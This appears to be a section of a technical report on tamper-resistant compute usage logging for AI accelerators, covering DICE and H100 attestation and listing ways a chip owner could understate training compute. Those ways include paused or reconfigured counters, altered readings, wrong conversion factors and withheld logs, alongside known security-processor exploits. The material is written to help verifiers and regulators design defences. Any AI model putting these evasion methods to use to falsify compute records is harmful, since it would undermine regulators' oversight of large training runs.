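Having several certifiers with separate keys would be safer. A verifier might accept a chip only if the manufacturer and two laboratories, chosen by different governments, had all certified its public key. It would then accept a fake device only if each of the three cooperated or made a mistake. Each laboratory would have to get the public key from the physical chip, because a list supplied by the factory could include fakes.

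A shared registry would also make some frauds visible, such as two keys for one serial number or more certified chips than the factory produced. It couldn't show that a certified chip's counter was accurate. According to Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft standard, part of the trust in any such system has to come from design reviews, factory audits and physical security.

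### How DICE ties a key to firmware

The Trusted Computing Group is an industry standards body. Its Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, is a small piece of hardware or early code that gives a chip a different key whenever its firmware changes. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out what happens each time the chip resets:

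1. DICE starts with sole access to a secret that is unique to the device.
2. It computes a hash of the first piece of firmware.
3. It combines the device secret and the hash into a new secret.
4. It blocks all access to the device secret until the next reset and erases any traces from memory.
5. It passes the new secret to the firmware and starts it.

The specification allows several ways to combine the two values. The stronger of its two examples is HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message. Nobody can calculate the result without the key or recover the key from the result.

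Later layers of firmware repeat the process. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* has each layer use its own secret in place of the device secret. Suppose the invented accelerator starts a boot loader, then its security firmware, then the logger. If d is the device secret and H is a hash function, the three layers receive these secrets:

s_1 = HMAC(d, H(boot loader))

s_2 = HMAC(s_1, H(security firmware))

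s_3 = HMAC(s_2, H(logger))

Each layer also has a key pair derived from its secret. Before a layer starts the next one, it signs a certificate containing the next layer's public key and firmware hash. The manufacturer certifies the boot loader's key, the boot loader certifies the security firmware's key, and the security firmware certifies the logger's key. The logger signs usage entries with its private key.

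Suppose the owner wants the logger to multiply by 2,048 instead of 4,096, which would halve the computing it reports. In hexadecimal, 4,096 is 1000 and 2,048 is 0800, so one byte of the program changes, from 10 to 08. The next table shows the effect, with invented values shortened to four characters.

| Value | Original logger | Logger with one byte changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boot loader's secret, s_1 | a41c | a41c |
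| Security firmware's secret, s_2 | 7be2 | 7be2 |
| Hash of the logger | 3d90 | c6f5 |
| Logger's secret, s_3 | 58ab | 0e37 |
| Logger's public key | d214 | 91c8 |

DICE lets the altered logger run, because blocking it is the job of secure boot. The altered logger gets a valid certificate, but the verifier rejects its entries because the hash in the certificate, c6f5, doesn't match an approved version. The altered logger also can't sign with the original key, because the chip never calculates 58ab when it loads the altered code.

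Changing the security firmware would change both s_2 and s_3. Changing the boot loader would change all three secrets, and the manufacturer's certificate would no longer match. A manufacturer can avoid recertifying chips by putting the first layer in permanent memory. Every approved update to the logger also produces a new key, so the verifier needs the chip's identity to connect entries from before and after the update.

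The scheme depends on each layer's secret staying private. Anyone who learned s_2 could combine it with the approved logger's public hash to calculate the logger's private key. Each layer should therefore erase its secret before it starts the next layer. If a secret leaks, updating the firmware of the layer that leaked it produces a new secret.

The device secret, d, is even more sensitive. According to the specification, the manufacturer may know it, depending on how the factory installs it. A manufacturer with a copy of d could calculate the logger's key for every approved version, including future ones, without access to the chip. DICE therefore makes it more important to generate the secret on the chip.

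The specification also allows a kind of DICE that its manufacturer can update, and those updates don't change any of the keys. A dishonest manufacturer could use such an update to make DICE report the wrong hash. A verifier worried about the manufacturer should insist on the other permitted kind, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory.

### How the H100 proves its firmware

The H100 uses a similar method. It mixes a secret stored in its fuses with certain firmware hashes to produce an attestation key, which signs reports about the GPU. A verifier needs five certificates to check a report.

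| Certificate | What it identifies | Where the verifier gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Nvidia | Its own copy |
| Model | An authority for the GPU model | The driver |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual GPUs | The driver |
| Device identity | One GPU | The GPU |
| Attestation | The key that signs reports | The GPU, which signs it with its device identity key |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a chain of false certificates leading to a false root.

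The GPU and driver communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF that lets a device identify itself, report its firmware and agree on encryption keys. On the H100, the driver sends requests and the GPU System Processor responds. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* (2024) describes how SPDM can carry DICE certificates, which devices typically generate as they start up. An accelerator with a DICE-based logger could therefore deliver the logger's certificate through this existing protocol.

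Gu and colleagues traced how Nvidia's software checks an H100:

1. The verifier checks the signatures in the certificate chain and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
2. It requests a report from the GPU and checks the signature with the attestation certificate.
3. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report. The VBIOS is firmware stored on the GPU board that helps start the chip.
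4. It downloads two reference manifests, signed lists of the hashes Nvidia expects for those versions, and checks their certificates.
5. It compares the report's 64 firmware-measurement records with the manifests. Each record contains the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

Any mismatch means the GPU isn't in the expected state. A usage total wouldn't fit among these records because it changes constantly, so no manifest could list the right value in advance. A usage log would need a separate signed message.

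Other companies' services still depend on Nvidia for much of this. Intel's service can check Intel processors and up to eight Nvidia GPUs in one request (Intel, 2026). By default, it forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia and includes Nvidia's answer in its result. It can also use a local verifier, but that verifier still gets the manifests and revocation status from Nvidia. Intel's signature on the result therefore adds little protection against a dishonest Nvidia.

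Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs shows a separate identity for each, confirms that debugging is off, and lists the driver and VBIOS versions. The GPUs' certificate chains expire at the end of the year 9999, so a stolen attestation key would stay usable until someone noticed the theft and Nvidia revoked its certificate. (Physical attacks such as TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from server processors, show that this kind of theft is possible.)

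### What changes with Blackwell

The most useful change for a usage log is that Fleet Intelligence can attest a Blackwell GPU's firmware while the profiling counters are running.

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs but, to save time, leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to add NVLink encryption. That could help with Petrie and Aarne's plan to add up the computation used for one model, because their guarantee processors must identify which chip sent each piece of data.

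Another planned feature, Trusted I/O, would let a GPU read a customer's protected memory directly once the processor had checked the GPU's identity and firmware over SPDM. Nvidia's release notes for driver 590 indicated that neither Hopper nor Blackwell supported it yet, although the first supporting code reached Linux in February 2026. Trusted I/O would speed up confidential computing, but a usage log doesn't need it because log entries are tiny and can leave the chip through ordinary memory.

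### What to put in each entry

The attestation has to cover the key that signs the log. Otherwise, an owner could send a genuine attestation report from an H100 along with log entries signed by a key on a laptop, and both would pass verification. DICE covers the key through the logger's certificate. On a chip without DICE, the firmware could put a hash of the log's public key in its attestation report.

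A verifier shouldn't accept the GPU's existing reports as signatures on usage figures, even if they contain hashes of log entries. To request a report, a verifier sends a 32-byte nonce, which the GPU includes in what it signs. SHA-256, a common hash function, also produces 32 bytes, so the owner could invent a usage entry, submit its hash as the nonce and receive a valid report containing that hash. The report would show only that the GPU had received those 32 bytes.

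The logger should put all the following fields under one signature. The sample values continue entry 73 from the invented accelerator.

| Field | Sample value | Substitution it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip identity | A-0417 | An idle chip's reading for a busy chip's |
| Logger hash and security version | 3d90, version 12 | A reading from altered or outdated firmware for one from approved firmware |
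| Counter configuration | Completed matrix instructions, all formats | A count of a rare event for a count of all matrix work |
| Verifier's challenge | Nonce 62d1, issued that morning | An old or prepared entry for a new one |
| Start and end readings | 5.184 × 10^15 and 5.256 × 10^15 | A count from part of the interval for the full count |
| Restart count and serial number | 3 and 73 | A repeated entry for a missing one |
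| Debug status | Off | A reading from a chip open to debugging for one from a locked chip |
| Entry type | Usage log | A signature on some other message for one on a log entry |

The logger has to fill in these fields itself and not accept them from the host.

The configuration is the hardest field to get right. A logger could read the counter's settings at the start and end of each interval and find them correct both times, even if someone had switched the counter to a rare event in between. The hardware could prevent this by locking the settings until the next restart, or it could record every change in a running hash that the host can't reset. The *DICE Attestation Architecture* describes integrity registers that could hold this hash, because they can accumulate updates made while the device is running.

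Settings fixed at start-up are easier to handle. Sample code in slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference hashes each layer's configuration together with its code. If the logger's configuration included its counter settings, starting the logger with a different event to count would change its key, just as changing its code would.

The nonce doesn't have to be different for each chip, since the entry identifies the chip. In Intel's sample, both GPUs return the same nonce. A verifier could publish one nonce each morning for 100,000 accelerators. An entry containing it must have been signed after publication, so the owner can't prepare Tuesday's entries on Monday. The nonce doesn't prove that the logger made the entry at ten past twelve. For that, the verifier has to rely on the clock or on how soon the entry arrived.

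Including the firmware's identity also makes it easier to respond to a flaw. Under the draft architecture, an authority can revoke every certificate that lists a particular firmware hash. If researchers found a bug in version 12 of the logger, the authority could reject that version on all chips with one item in its revocation list. The chips could then install version 13 and receive new keys.

### Loaded code and running code

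All of these hashes describe the firmware as it was when the chip loaded it. The Trusted Computing Group's draft has a flag for this limit, "notRuntimeMeasured", which a device sets when nothing checks the code again after it enters memory.

Suppose the accelerator loads the approved logger at midnight. Five minutes later, the owner exploits a bug to change the multiplier in memory from 4,096 to 2,048. The logger already has its private key, so it keeps signing entries. A new attestation at noon would report the same hash, 3d90, because the chip calculated that hash at midnight. A fresh nonce would prove that the report was new, but not that the chip had hashed the code again.

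Another processor could hash the running logger's code every few minutes. The logger might be only a few kilobytes, so hashing it would take little time. An attacker who knew when a check was due could restore the original code beforehand, so the checks should come at random times. The running total is harder to check this way because it is supposed to change. Restarting the logger from a clean copy would undo a change in memory, but the attacker could exploit the same bug again.

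Checking the code also doesn't help if the logger receives a false count. If the hypothetical accelerator used an ordinary performance counter, the owner could reset it during an interval and then load a starting value slightly above the previous reading. The approved logger would subtract the two readings correctly but sign a total far too low.

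## How can a correctly signed log contain false numbers?

A log can be wrong even when its key, certificates and firmware are all genuine. The number may have been false before the logger received it, as when a reset counter feeds an approved logger. True entries may also be missing or counted towards the wrong model.

A training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 of the invented accelerators, each performing 2.95 × 10^17 FLOP every ten minutes, lasts about 28 days and produces 41 million log entries. If the log understates the work by 20%, the total is 0.96 × 10^25, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, even though every signature is valid. Accidental counter error on a run this large should be only a few percent. But the provider could defend the figure as an estimate, since the Commission's guidelines tolerate an error of 30%.

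### Where a fifth of the work could disappear

| Step | What must be true | What can go wrong | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work reaches the counter | The meter covers every circuit that can do useful arithmetic | Work runs on circuits outside the meter | Meter all arithmetic units and test each one |
| Count | The counter runs all the time and counts the agreed event | Someone pauses it, resets it or sets it to another event | Log settings, restarts and idle time |
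| Read | The logger receives the number that was in the counter | Another component changes the reading on the way | A dedicated connection or authenticated readings |
| Convert | The factors match the chip and the number format | A wrong factor shrinks the total | Keep the factors out of the owner's hands |
| Format and export | Every interval has exactly one entry | Entries go missing | Serial numbers, and a rule for gaps |
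| Assign | Each entry counts towards the right chip and the right model | A busy chip's work appears under another chip or model | Pair counters with loggers, and register chips |

Each of these failures could account for the whole 20%, and none necessarily requires compromised security firmware or physical interference with the chip.

Work that the meter doesn't count would be slow if it had to run on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. On an H100, these run at a sixteenth of the tensor cores' speed, so moving a fifth of the run onto them would make it take more than three times as long, even if both kinds of unit worked at once. A gap in the meter's coverage of the tensor cores would be much more useful to a cheat. If the meter missed 26 of the chip's 132 multiprocessors, the log would omit about 20% of the work and the run would be no slower. Running programs with known operation counts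 on every multiprocessor should expose such a gap before the chip goes on sale.

A counter could also miss a fifth of the work if it is turned off for two minutes in every ten. On today's GPUs such a pause is visible, because Nvidia's monitoring software saves blank values while the counter is off. Setting the counter to count a rare event is harder to spot, because the readings look like those of an idle chip.

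O'Gara and colleagues list falsified meters as a possible attack on "compute accounting", their term for signed measurements of a training run's computation. They warn that securing each component separately is not enough, because readings must also be protected on their way from the performance counters to the secure component. If software on that route multiplied each increase by 0.8, a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 would be logged as 0.96 × 10^25. The false readings would still rise when the chip was busy, level off when it was idle and never fall, so a verifier who checked only for falling totals would find nothing wrong.

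A wrong conversion factor may not look like an attack. Suppose 40% of the run's operations are in FP8, but the logger records only how many cycles the tensor cores were active and treats them all as BF16. FP8 operations take half as many cycles, so the log misses half of that 40%, or a fifth of the total. Prepayment electricity meters have had a similar weakness. *Monitoring and Metering* (2020), a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a make of meter that converted the money a customer paid into electricity at a stored price. Sales staff discovered that if they set the price to almost nothing, the meter would run almost forever.

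To hide a fifth of the run by omission, the owner would have to withhold about eight million log entries. Inspectors could use serial numbers to detect entries missing from the middle of a chip's log, but not to detect a chip whose entire log is missing. The owner could therefore submit complete logs for 8,000 chips and none for the other 2,000. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting and say inspectors can rule it out only if they know which chips were in the cluster.

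The owner could also submit every log in full but falsely say that those 2,000 chips had been working on another model. The signed chip identity doesn't show which model the work was for. If the logger is on a separate card, the owner could make it report on an idle accelerator instead of the busy one it belongs with. O'Gara and colleagues suggest component pairing, where parts compare identifiers and work only with the parts they were paired with.

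### Can the host change today's counters?

Monfared and colleagues warn that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, but they cite no source for this and did not test it. Their experiments measured how long a GPU takes to solve puzzles while it is also running a language model. The evidence for the claim has to come from elsewhere, and it is different for resetting, forging and suppressing.

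Suppression is well established, since administrators can pause collection and Nvidia disables the counters in full confidential mode.

Resetting the counters is a likely way to falsify a log, because software on the host already decides what they record in ordinary use. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used GPU counters to detect attacks on running programs. Its host software enabled a group of counters through Nvidia's developer interface and chose the event each one counted. Someone with the same control who wants a low total could choose the wrong events instead of resetting the counters.

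The host can certainly forge a count by changing a reading after it leaves the GPU, but it is less certain that the host can write a chosen value into the counter itself. Gu and colleagues support that possibility by stating that administrators can freely change the H100's registers, but their scan only read the registers. Ansari bases his doubts about reused counters on the RAND paper, not on a test.

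The claim is therefore sound for any log whose readings pass through the host, and plausible but unproven for a log whose readings go straight to firmware on the chip. An outside laboratory could settle the second case, but would have to repeat its tests for each GPU generation.

Work on GPU security does not always consider an attacker who owns the chip. Almusaddar and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the counters or their data. That is reasonable for the attacker they have in mind, a remote user without special privileges, but not for an owner. They also propose a hardware version that would check the counters on the chip without involving the CPU or driver, and estimate that it would slow programs by 4.6% on average. A usage logger could read the counters in a similar way and would need far fewer readings.

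### What happened with tachographs

Europe has long experience with a certified recorder whose owner may want it to record too little. Most heavy lorries there must carry a tachograph, a sealed instrument that records speed, distance and driving time so that authorities can enforce limits on drivers' hours. In most models of the past few decades, the tachograph detects movement through a sensor in the gearbox, which sends electrical pulses as the drive shaft turns.

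Anderson's 1998 study for the British transport department, *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, used a survey of 1,060 tachograph convictions, 854 of drivers and 206 of operators. The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalent in a usage log.

| Type of fraud | Drivers | Operators | Equivalent in a usage log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse of charts or procedures, without tampering | 68% | 71% | Missing logs, or true entries under the wrong model |
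| Interference with the sensor, cable or power supply | 25% | 21% | A paused counter or an altered reading |
| Tampering with the recorder, mostly by miscalibration | 5% | 7% | A wrong conversion factor |
| Radio-controlled devices in the cable | Under 1% | Under 1% | A reading altered only when it suits the owner |

In the most common kind of fraud, the recorder worked correctly. Two drivers would set out from Dundee and Southampton, about 800 km apart, meet halfway, swap lorries, insert new paper charts and drive home. The charts made it look as if each driver had stopped at the halfway point and spent every other night there, when both were driving illegally long hours. A simpler fraud was miscalibration, in which corrupt fitters often set the instrument to show about 90% of the true speed.

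These figures include just the offences that authorities could prove. Only six convictions involved radio-controlled devices, but Anderson reports that their use was thought to be spreading. Police who stopped a speeding lorry and couldn't find the device had trouble getting a conviction, because the sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar. A validly signed but false usage log could likewise help a dishonest AI company dispute other evidence against it.

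A change in tachograph technology had already made one kind of fraud easier. Older tachographs took their motion from a rotating cable, and anyone who jammed the mechanism was likely to break the cable or strip the gears. After electrical pulses replaced the cable, an interruption only made the lorry appear to be parked. Convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold.

The next step was to protect the pulses with cryptography. New lorries have had digital tachographs since 2006, and EU rules required the sensor to encrypt its signal. A new recorder pairs with the first sensor that sends it a secret key, and from then on accepts signals only from that sensor. A workshop needs a special card to pair the recorder with a replacement, and the recorder permanently records the change. In 2008 the trade magazine Commercial Motor explained that the system also recorded any attempt to interfere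 with the data.

According to Commercial Motor (2010), the most common way to tamper with digital tachographs in lorries was to put a strong magnet next to the gearbox sensor, which made the tachograph show a moving lorry as stationary. *Monitoring and Metering* also describes a more elaborate device that simulated a gearbox, so that the genuine sensor measured false motion. The sensor encrypted the false pulses correctly, and the recorder accepted them.

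The EU banned such devices in 2009 and, from 2012, required new vehicles to have a second source of motion data. SOE's *Do you feel lucky*, an article for transport engineers, says this made fraud easier to detect because newer recorders also receive a signal from the anti-lock brakes or a similar system. It advises operators to look for parts that wear out too early for the recorded mileage. Since June 2019, new vehicles have needed "smart" tachographs, which record the lorry's position by satellite at the start and end of each trip and every three hours in between. A second version became compulsory on 19 August 2025 for all heavy vehicles working outside the EU country where they are registered (Fleet.ie, *EU road transport ready for smart tacho deadline (G2V2)*, 2025).

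Nobody seems to know how much tampering remains. *Monitoring and Metering* says no one has collected figures comparing fraud on digital and older tachographs. Officials thought that impossible journeys were about as easy to detect as before but that digital tampering devices were harder to find. ROADPOL, a European network of traffic police, gathers central statistics only during three weeks of checks a year, according to one of its officers in Pluton Logistics' *Frederic Martin, ROADPOL*.

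Inspection results don't show how common tachograph manipulation is. The European Labour Authority's *97 infringements detected during joint road transport checks belgium* reports that 97 of 168 vehicles (58%) broke some rule, but the checks also covered brakes, loads and unpaid taxes. Inspectors found manipulated tachographs in another series of checks, but they had used remote readers to choose which vehicles to stop, according to the European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections*.

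Penalties may have mattered as much as the technology. Commercial Motor reported that a British court fined a driver £200 for putting a magnet on his sensor, although the maximum penalty was £5,000 and two years in prison. Foreign drivers often ignored British court summonses. In March 2018 Britain allowed roadside fines for past offences visible in a driver's records, and fines rose nearly tenfold. Trans.info reported that inspectors in Germany who found a complex manipulation device took the lorry off the road and demanded a €30,000 deposit.

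### What carries over to chips

When encryption protected the signal between the motion sensor and the tachograph in EU trucks, cheats began tampering with the sensor, the first unprotected step. Similarly, if a chipmaker protects a counter's reading but lets the host change the counter's settings, the chip's owner could use those settings to falsify the count. The EU took years to add a second source of motion data. A usage log could include other signals from the start, such as memory traffic and energy use, which should rise and fall with the operation count.

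More detail in the log would also help inspectors notice suspicious records. Anderson argued in 1998 that the fine trace on a paper chart often gave an experienced inspector reason to look closer, whereas a digital system would show either a violation or nothing. A log with only a FLOP total would have the same weakness as the digital system, although companies might object to disclosing more.

A calibration workshop's card can also set back the clock on a vehicle's recorder and make later entries unreadable. *Monitoring and Metering* describes the effort some countries make to keep these cards away from criminals. In 2011 Commercial Motor's *Beating the fraudsters* reported proposals for unannounced audits of workshops and rules against conflicts of interest. A freight trade body worried that the proposals would affect operators who calibrate their own vehicles. A similar conflict could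 arise with AI chips, because some AI companies, including Google, design their own accelerators. One company could build the meter, set its conversion factors and benefit from a low total.

*Monitoring and Metering* also criticises using the tachograph to control the lorry's speed limiter, because this gave anyone who wanted to go faster a reason to tamper with the record of working hours. Using one counter for reporting, licensing and billing would similarly give owners more reasons to tamper with it.

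Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A gearbox sensor is a separate part that a driver can reach with a spanner, while a counter on the accelerator's die is much harder to get at physically. The more likely equivalent of the magnet is software access. Software tampering also spreads more easily, because one program could affect every chip in a cluster, whereas each lorry needed its own device.

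There are also far fewer potential offenders among AI companies than among lorry drivers. Few organisations can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator could examine each of them much more closely than police can examine lorries. Anderson's informants thought that 5–10% of British lorry drivers were persistent offenders and that about half offended occasionally, but we can infer little about AI companies from these rates.

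The biggest difference is that roads have known lengths. According to Anderson, inspectors usually detected tampering by comparing the record with the journey. Dundee is about 800 km from Southampton, so a chart that showed 600 km had to be false. A training run has no such fixed length, so the verifier can't tell from a total of 0.96 × 10^25 alone that it is false. To detect the missing fifth, the verifier needs either an independent measurement or a log in which cheating leaves visible evidence.

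### Rules for the measurement path

The logger should accept readings only from the counter it is paired with. Wiring can guarantee this on a single die, and a secret key can do it between separate parts. Technicians will sometimes have to replace a part and pair the new one, so the log needs a permanent record of each new pairing that can't be mistaken for another event. One digital tachograph used the same error code for a new sensor pairing as for a power cut, so a dishonest workshop could pass off a new pairing as a power cut.

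The log should account for idle time and counter settings as well as work. At 1,830 MHz, ten minutes contain about 1.1 × 10^12 clock cycles. If the tensor cores were active half the time, the entry should show 5.5 × 10^11 active cycles and the same number of idle ones. If someone paused the counters for two minutes, the two figures would add up to only 8.8 × 10^11, a fifth less than the total. Detecting that gap requires a separate counter that records the total number of cycles and that nobody can pause. The comparison wouldn't expose a counter set to a rare event, because the active and idle cycles would still add up to the total, so the entry also has to include the setting and any changes to it.

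Every interval needs a numbered entry, even if the chip was idle. A chip without power can't write one, so its first entry after a restart should give how long the power was off, measured by a clock that the owner can't set.

Any failure should be visible and should not benefit the owner. One make of prepayment meter gave unlimited credit if its circuitry was destroyed, and customers soon learned to destroy it. Counting a missing entry in a usage log as zero would be the same mistake. The verifier could instead assume that the chip ran at peak speed throughout the gap, which for a chip as fast as an H100 means about 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP every ten minutes. An owner who withheld a fifth of the entries from the example would then raise the total from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP.

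Applying this rule strictly would punish honest owners, because chips break and data centres lose power. But exceptions need limits, because deliberate damage can be hard to prove. A driver whose tachograph card fails may drive without one for 15 days while waiting for a replacement. Static electricity destroys about 1% of cards a year, so it is hard to prove that a driver destroyed one on purpose. A small fixed allowance would be safer than accepting excuses case by case. If the verifier ignored gaps in up to 1% of intervals, the owner in the earlier example could hide at most 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the run, even if every chip ran at peak speed during the gaps.

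The owner should not control the conversion rules. If the verifier receives a separate count for each number format and does the conversion itself, it avoids the one-fifth loss from treating FP8 as BF16. If the chip does the conversion, any change to the conversion factors should require signatures from people who don't work for the owner. Nobody should be able to both change a factor and delete log entries, as the holder of a tachograph workshop card effectively can.

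A company could follow all of these rules and still attribute the work of 2,000 chips to another model, even though each chip counted correctly and logged every interval. To find the missing 0.24 × 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to trace how data moved between the chips, for example with the session lists that Petrie and Aarne propose.

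## How well have security processors held up against software attacks?

A usage log is only as reliable as the security firmware that signs it, and researchers have broken such firmware many times. Flaws in Intel's and AMD's security processors have exposed the keys that prove a chip's identity, and some of those flaws are permanent. Security processors with narrower functions have held up better, which is encouraging for usage logging, a simple task.

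### Five breaks

| Target | Kind of flaw | Access needed | What an attacker could gain | Can a patch fix it? | Which chips have it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel Management Engine, 2017 | Buffer overflows and privilege errors in firmware | Local or physical; for one flaw, a remote administrator login | Hidden code and false attestations | Yes, with new firmware and new keys | First to eighth generation Core, and several server lines |
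| Nvidia Tegra boot ROM, 2018 (CVE-2018-6242) | Missing length check on USB data | The USB port | Control before secure boot starts | No | Older Tegra chips, including those in over 14 million Nintendo Switch consoles |
| Intel boot ROM, 2019 (CVE-2019-0090) | Memory protection off during start-up | Control of a neighbouring component | Root and attestation keys | No, but firmware can block known routes | Most Intel chipsets of the previous five years |
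| AMD PSP, 2019 | Firmware flaws, and no block on old versions | Control of the server | The key behind attestation | Not on that generation | First-generation EPYC |
| AMD microcode check, 2025 (CVE-2024-56161) | Unsuitable cryptographic function with a published key | Local administrator rights | Changes to how the processor works | Yes, with a BIOS update | Zen 1 to Zen 5 |

Security teams usually treat a flaw as less urgent if attackers need administrator rights or physical access. An accelerator's owner has both, so a verifier can't rely much on either requirement to prevent an attack.

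### Errors in permanent boot code

Intel's Management Engine is a small computer inside the company's chipsets. It checks the firmware of neighbouring components, holds keys and answers attestation requests. Intel (2020) explains that on older chips, the circuit that keeps other components out of the engine's memory is off by default. The boot ROM takes several hundred microseconds to turn it on, and in that time a compromised component can read or change the memory.

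The ROM is part of the silicon, so Intel couldn't replace it. New firmware works around the flaw by blocking the known routes of attack, and newer chips have the protection on from the start. Positive Technologies, the security company that demonstrated the attack, warns in *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* that no firmware update can remove the flaw and that nobody can detect the theft of a key.

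Intel points out that the demonstration used a board whose manufacturer had not locked its factory settings. Such boards shouldn't reach customers, but an AI company that designs its own accelerators would have many of them.

On servers, the engine also handles power management and telemetry. Intel lists "Telemetry data are not trusted" as one consequence of a break, which is a close precedent for a false usage log.

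Nvidia's boot-ROM error was in Tegra, its family of mobile processors. In April 2018, Kate Temkin and other console researchers disclosed that the ROM accepted data from the USB port without properly checking its length. Nvidia could fix the ROM in future chips but not in consoles already sold.

A similar error in the invented accelerator could expose d, the device secret from which DICE derives all the other keys. The designer should therefore keep the permanent code tiny and have the hardware turn on every memory protection before that code runs.

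### Commands from the host

The 2017 flaws were in the Management Engine's updatable firmware. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies reported the first of them, and Intel then reviewed the whole engine. Intel (2017) lists eight entries, five of them for buffer overflows, in which data too long for its allotted space overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker could impersonate the engine in attestation or run code that the operating system couldn't see. Two of the entries concern a remote-management feature, and an attacker could exploit one of those flaws over a network.

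Attackers can try to exploit any feature that accepts outside input, and Nvidia's GPU System Processor accepts at least 1,588 types of command from the driver.

A separate metering core could work with only two commands, one to submit a 32-byte nonce and one to fetch the latest entry. Neither needs variable-length input, so the core could reject any other input without interpreting it.

### Patches the owner may not want

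An owner who profits from a false log would rather leave a firmware flaw unpatched. Even after an update, the owner may be able to reinstall the old firmware, because the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid.

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) used firmware flaws in the PSP, the security processor on AMD's first-generation EPYC server chips, to extract the chip-specific keys that remote attestation depends on. AMD had already fixed the flaws, but the chips still accepted the earlier firmware. A dishonest cloud company could therefore get the keys and use them to vouch for protection that didn't exist. Buhren and colleagues concluded that software alone couldn't solve the problem on that generation of chips.

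Hardware can block old firmware, but chipmakers have not always built this in. Of the eight chip families in Intel's comparison, four supported it, and on three of those the computer's manufacturer had to enable it. A logger needs a permanent version counter that the owner can't turn off. Caliptra's minimum of 64 counter steps would cover one security fix a month for just over five years.

AMD's microcode flaw, EntrySign, also left patching to the owner. Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions, and AMD's chips are supposed to accept changes to it only if AMD has signed them. The signature check relied on a function that isn't a secure hash. TechSpot reports that since Zen 1, AMD had used the function with an example key published in documentation by NIST, the US standards agency. Anyone who recognised the key could forge an update.

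To demonstrate this, the Google researchers who found the flaw made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. A logger with a similar flaw might generate a signing key that its owner could guess.

The attacker needs local administrator rights and can defeat the protection of confidential virtual machines, according to SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections*. A complete fix requires a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating-system update, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026). Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, warns that attackers can also roll systems back to vulnerable microcode.

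CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module that would block the chip from running unless the firmware was up to date. This should force owners to install fixes for flaws elsewhere on the chip, but a flaw in the module itself might let the owner disable the check.

For a usage log, the verifier could stop accepting entries from vulnerable firmware. It would have to act quickly, because the 28-day training run in the earlier example could finish before a typical deadline for updating. Verification services have been slow to do this. In 2022, SGX.Fail found that some Intel machines with known flaws still passed as trusted months after the flaws were disclosed.

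### Keys that stay stolen

A patch can't protect a key that an attacker has already copied. After the 2017 flaws, Intel told customers to install new firmware and update the software that supplies new keys.

Intel's method for recovering from compromised firmware ties keys to firmware versions. The boot ROM combines the chip's root key with the firmware's security version number to produce a provisioning key. Intel's server then delivers a new attestation key that only the newer firmware can unlock. Someone who broke the old firmware can't calculate the new provisioning key without the root key. But the boot-ROM flaw can expose the root key, and Intel acknowledges that secure recovery is then impossible.

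DICE would give a logger much the same protection. The next table uses the secrets from the earlier DICE example.

| Where the flaw is | Secret at risk | What would restore trust in future entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logger | s_3 | A new version of the logger |
| Security firmware | s_2 | New security firmware, which changes s_2 and s_3 |
| Updatable boot loader | s_1 | A new boot loader and a new certificate from the manufacturer |
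| Permanent boot code | d | A new chip |

The verifier would also have to revoke the old keys. Past entries would remain doubtful even after the owner updated the software. If version 12 of the logger had been vulnerable for a year, nobody could tell from the signatures which of that year's entries were true.

Keys shared between chips make a leak worse. Intel encrypts the root keys in its chips' fuses, but *Intel x86 Root of Trust* (jake, 2020) quotes a warning from Positive Technologies that one encryption key serves an entire generation of chipsets. In March 2026, Ermolov extracted a different shared key from Gemini Lake processors, which Intel uses for its SGX protected programs. No patch can change that key because it is in the chips' fuses. An accelerator maker would do better to give every chip its own secret, with no family-wide key above it.

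### Server controllers and monitoring software

Nobody appears to have published a comparable break of the security processors in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, but the software and small computers around them have a poor recent security record.

Nvidia's security team reported in June 2025 that it had found 18 flaws in server-management firmware and built nine working exploits. The same month, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC management firmware to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login remotely, and it was reportedly the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to Cybersecurity News.

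In August 2026, researchers at the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in controllers from makers including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that their scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet.

Repairs can also fail. According to *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, one 2025 flaw in Supermicro's check on new firmware came from an incomplete fix for a flaw Nvidia had found earlier. A verifier who rejected the old version of a logger would want the new version tested before trusting it.

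In a good design, none of these controllers would hold the logger's key. They can still restart a server or interfere with its firmware, so the logger's designers should assume they are hostile, like the rest of the host.

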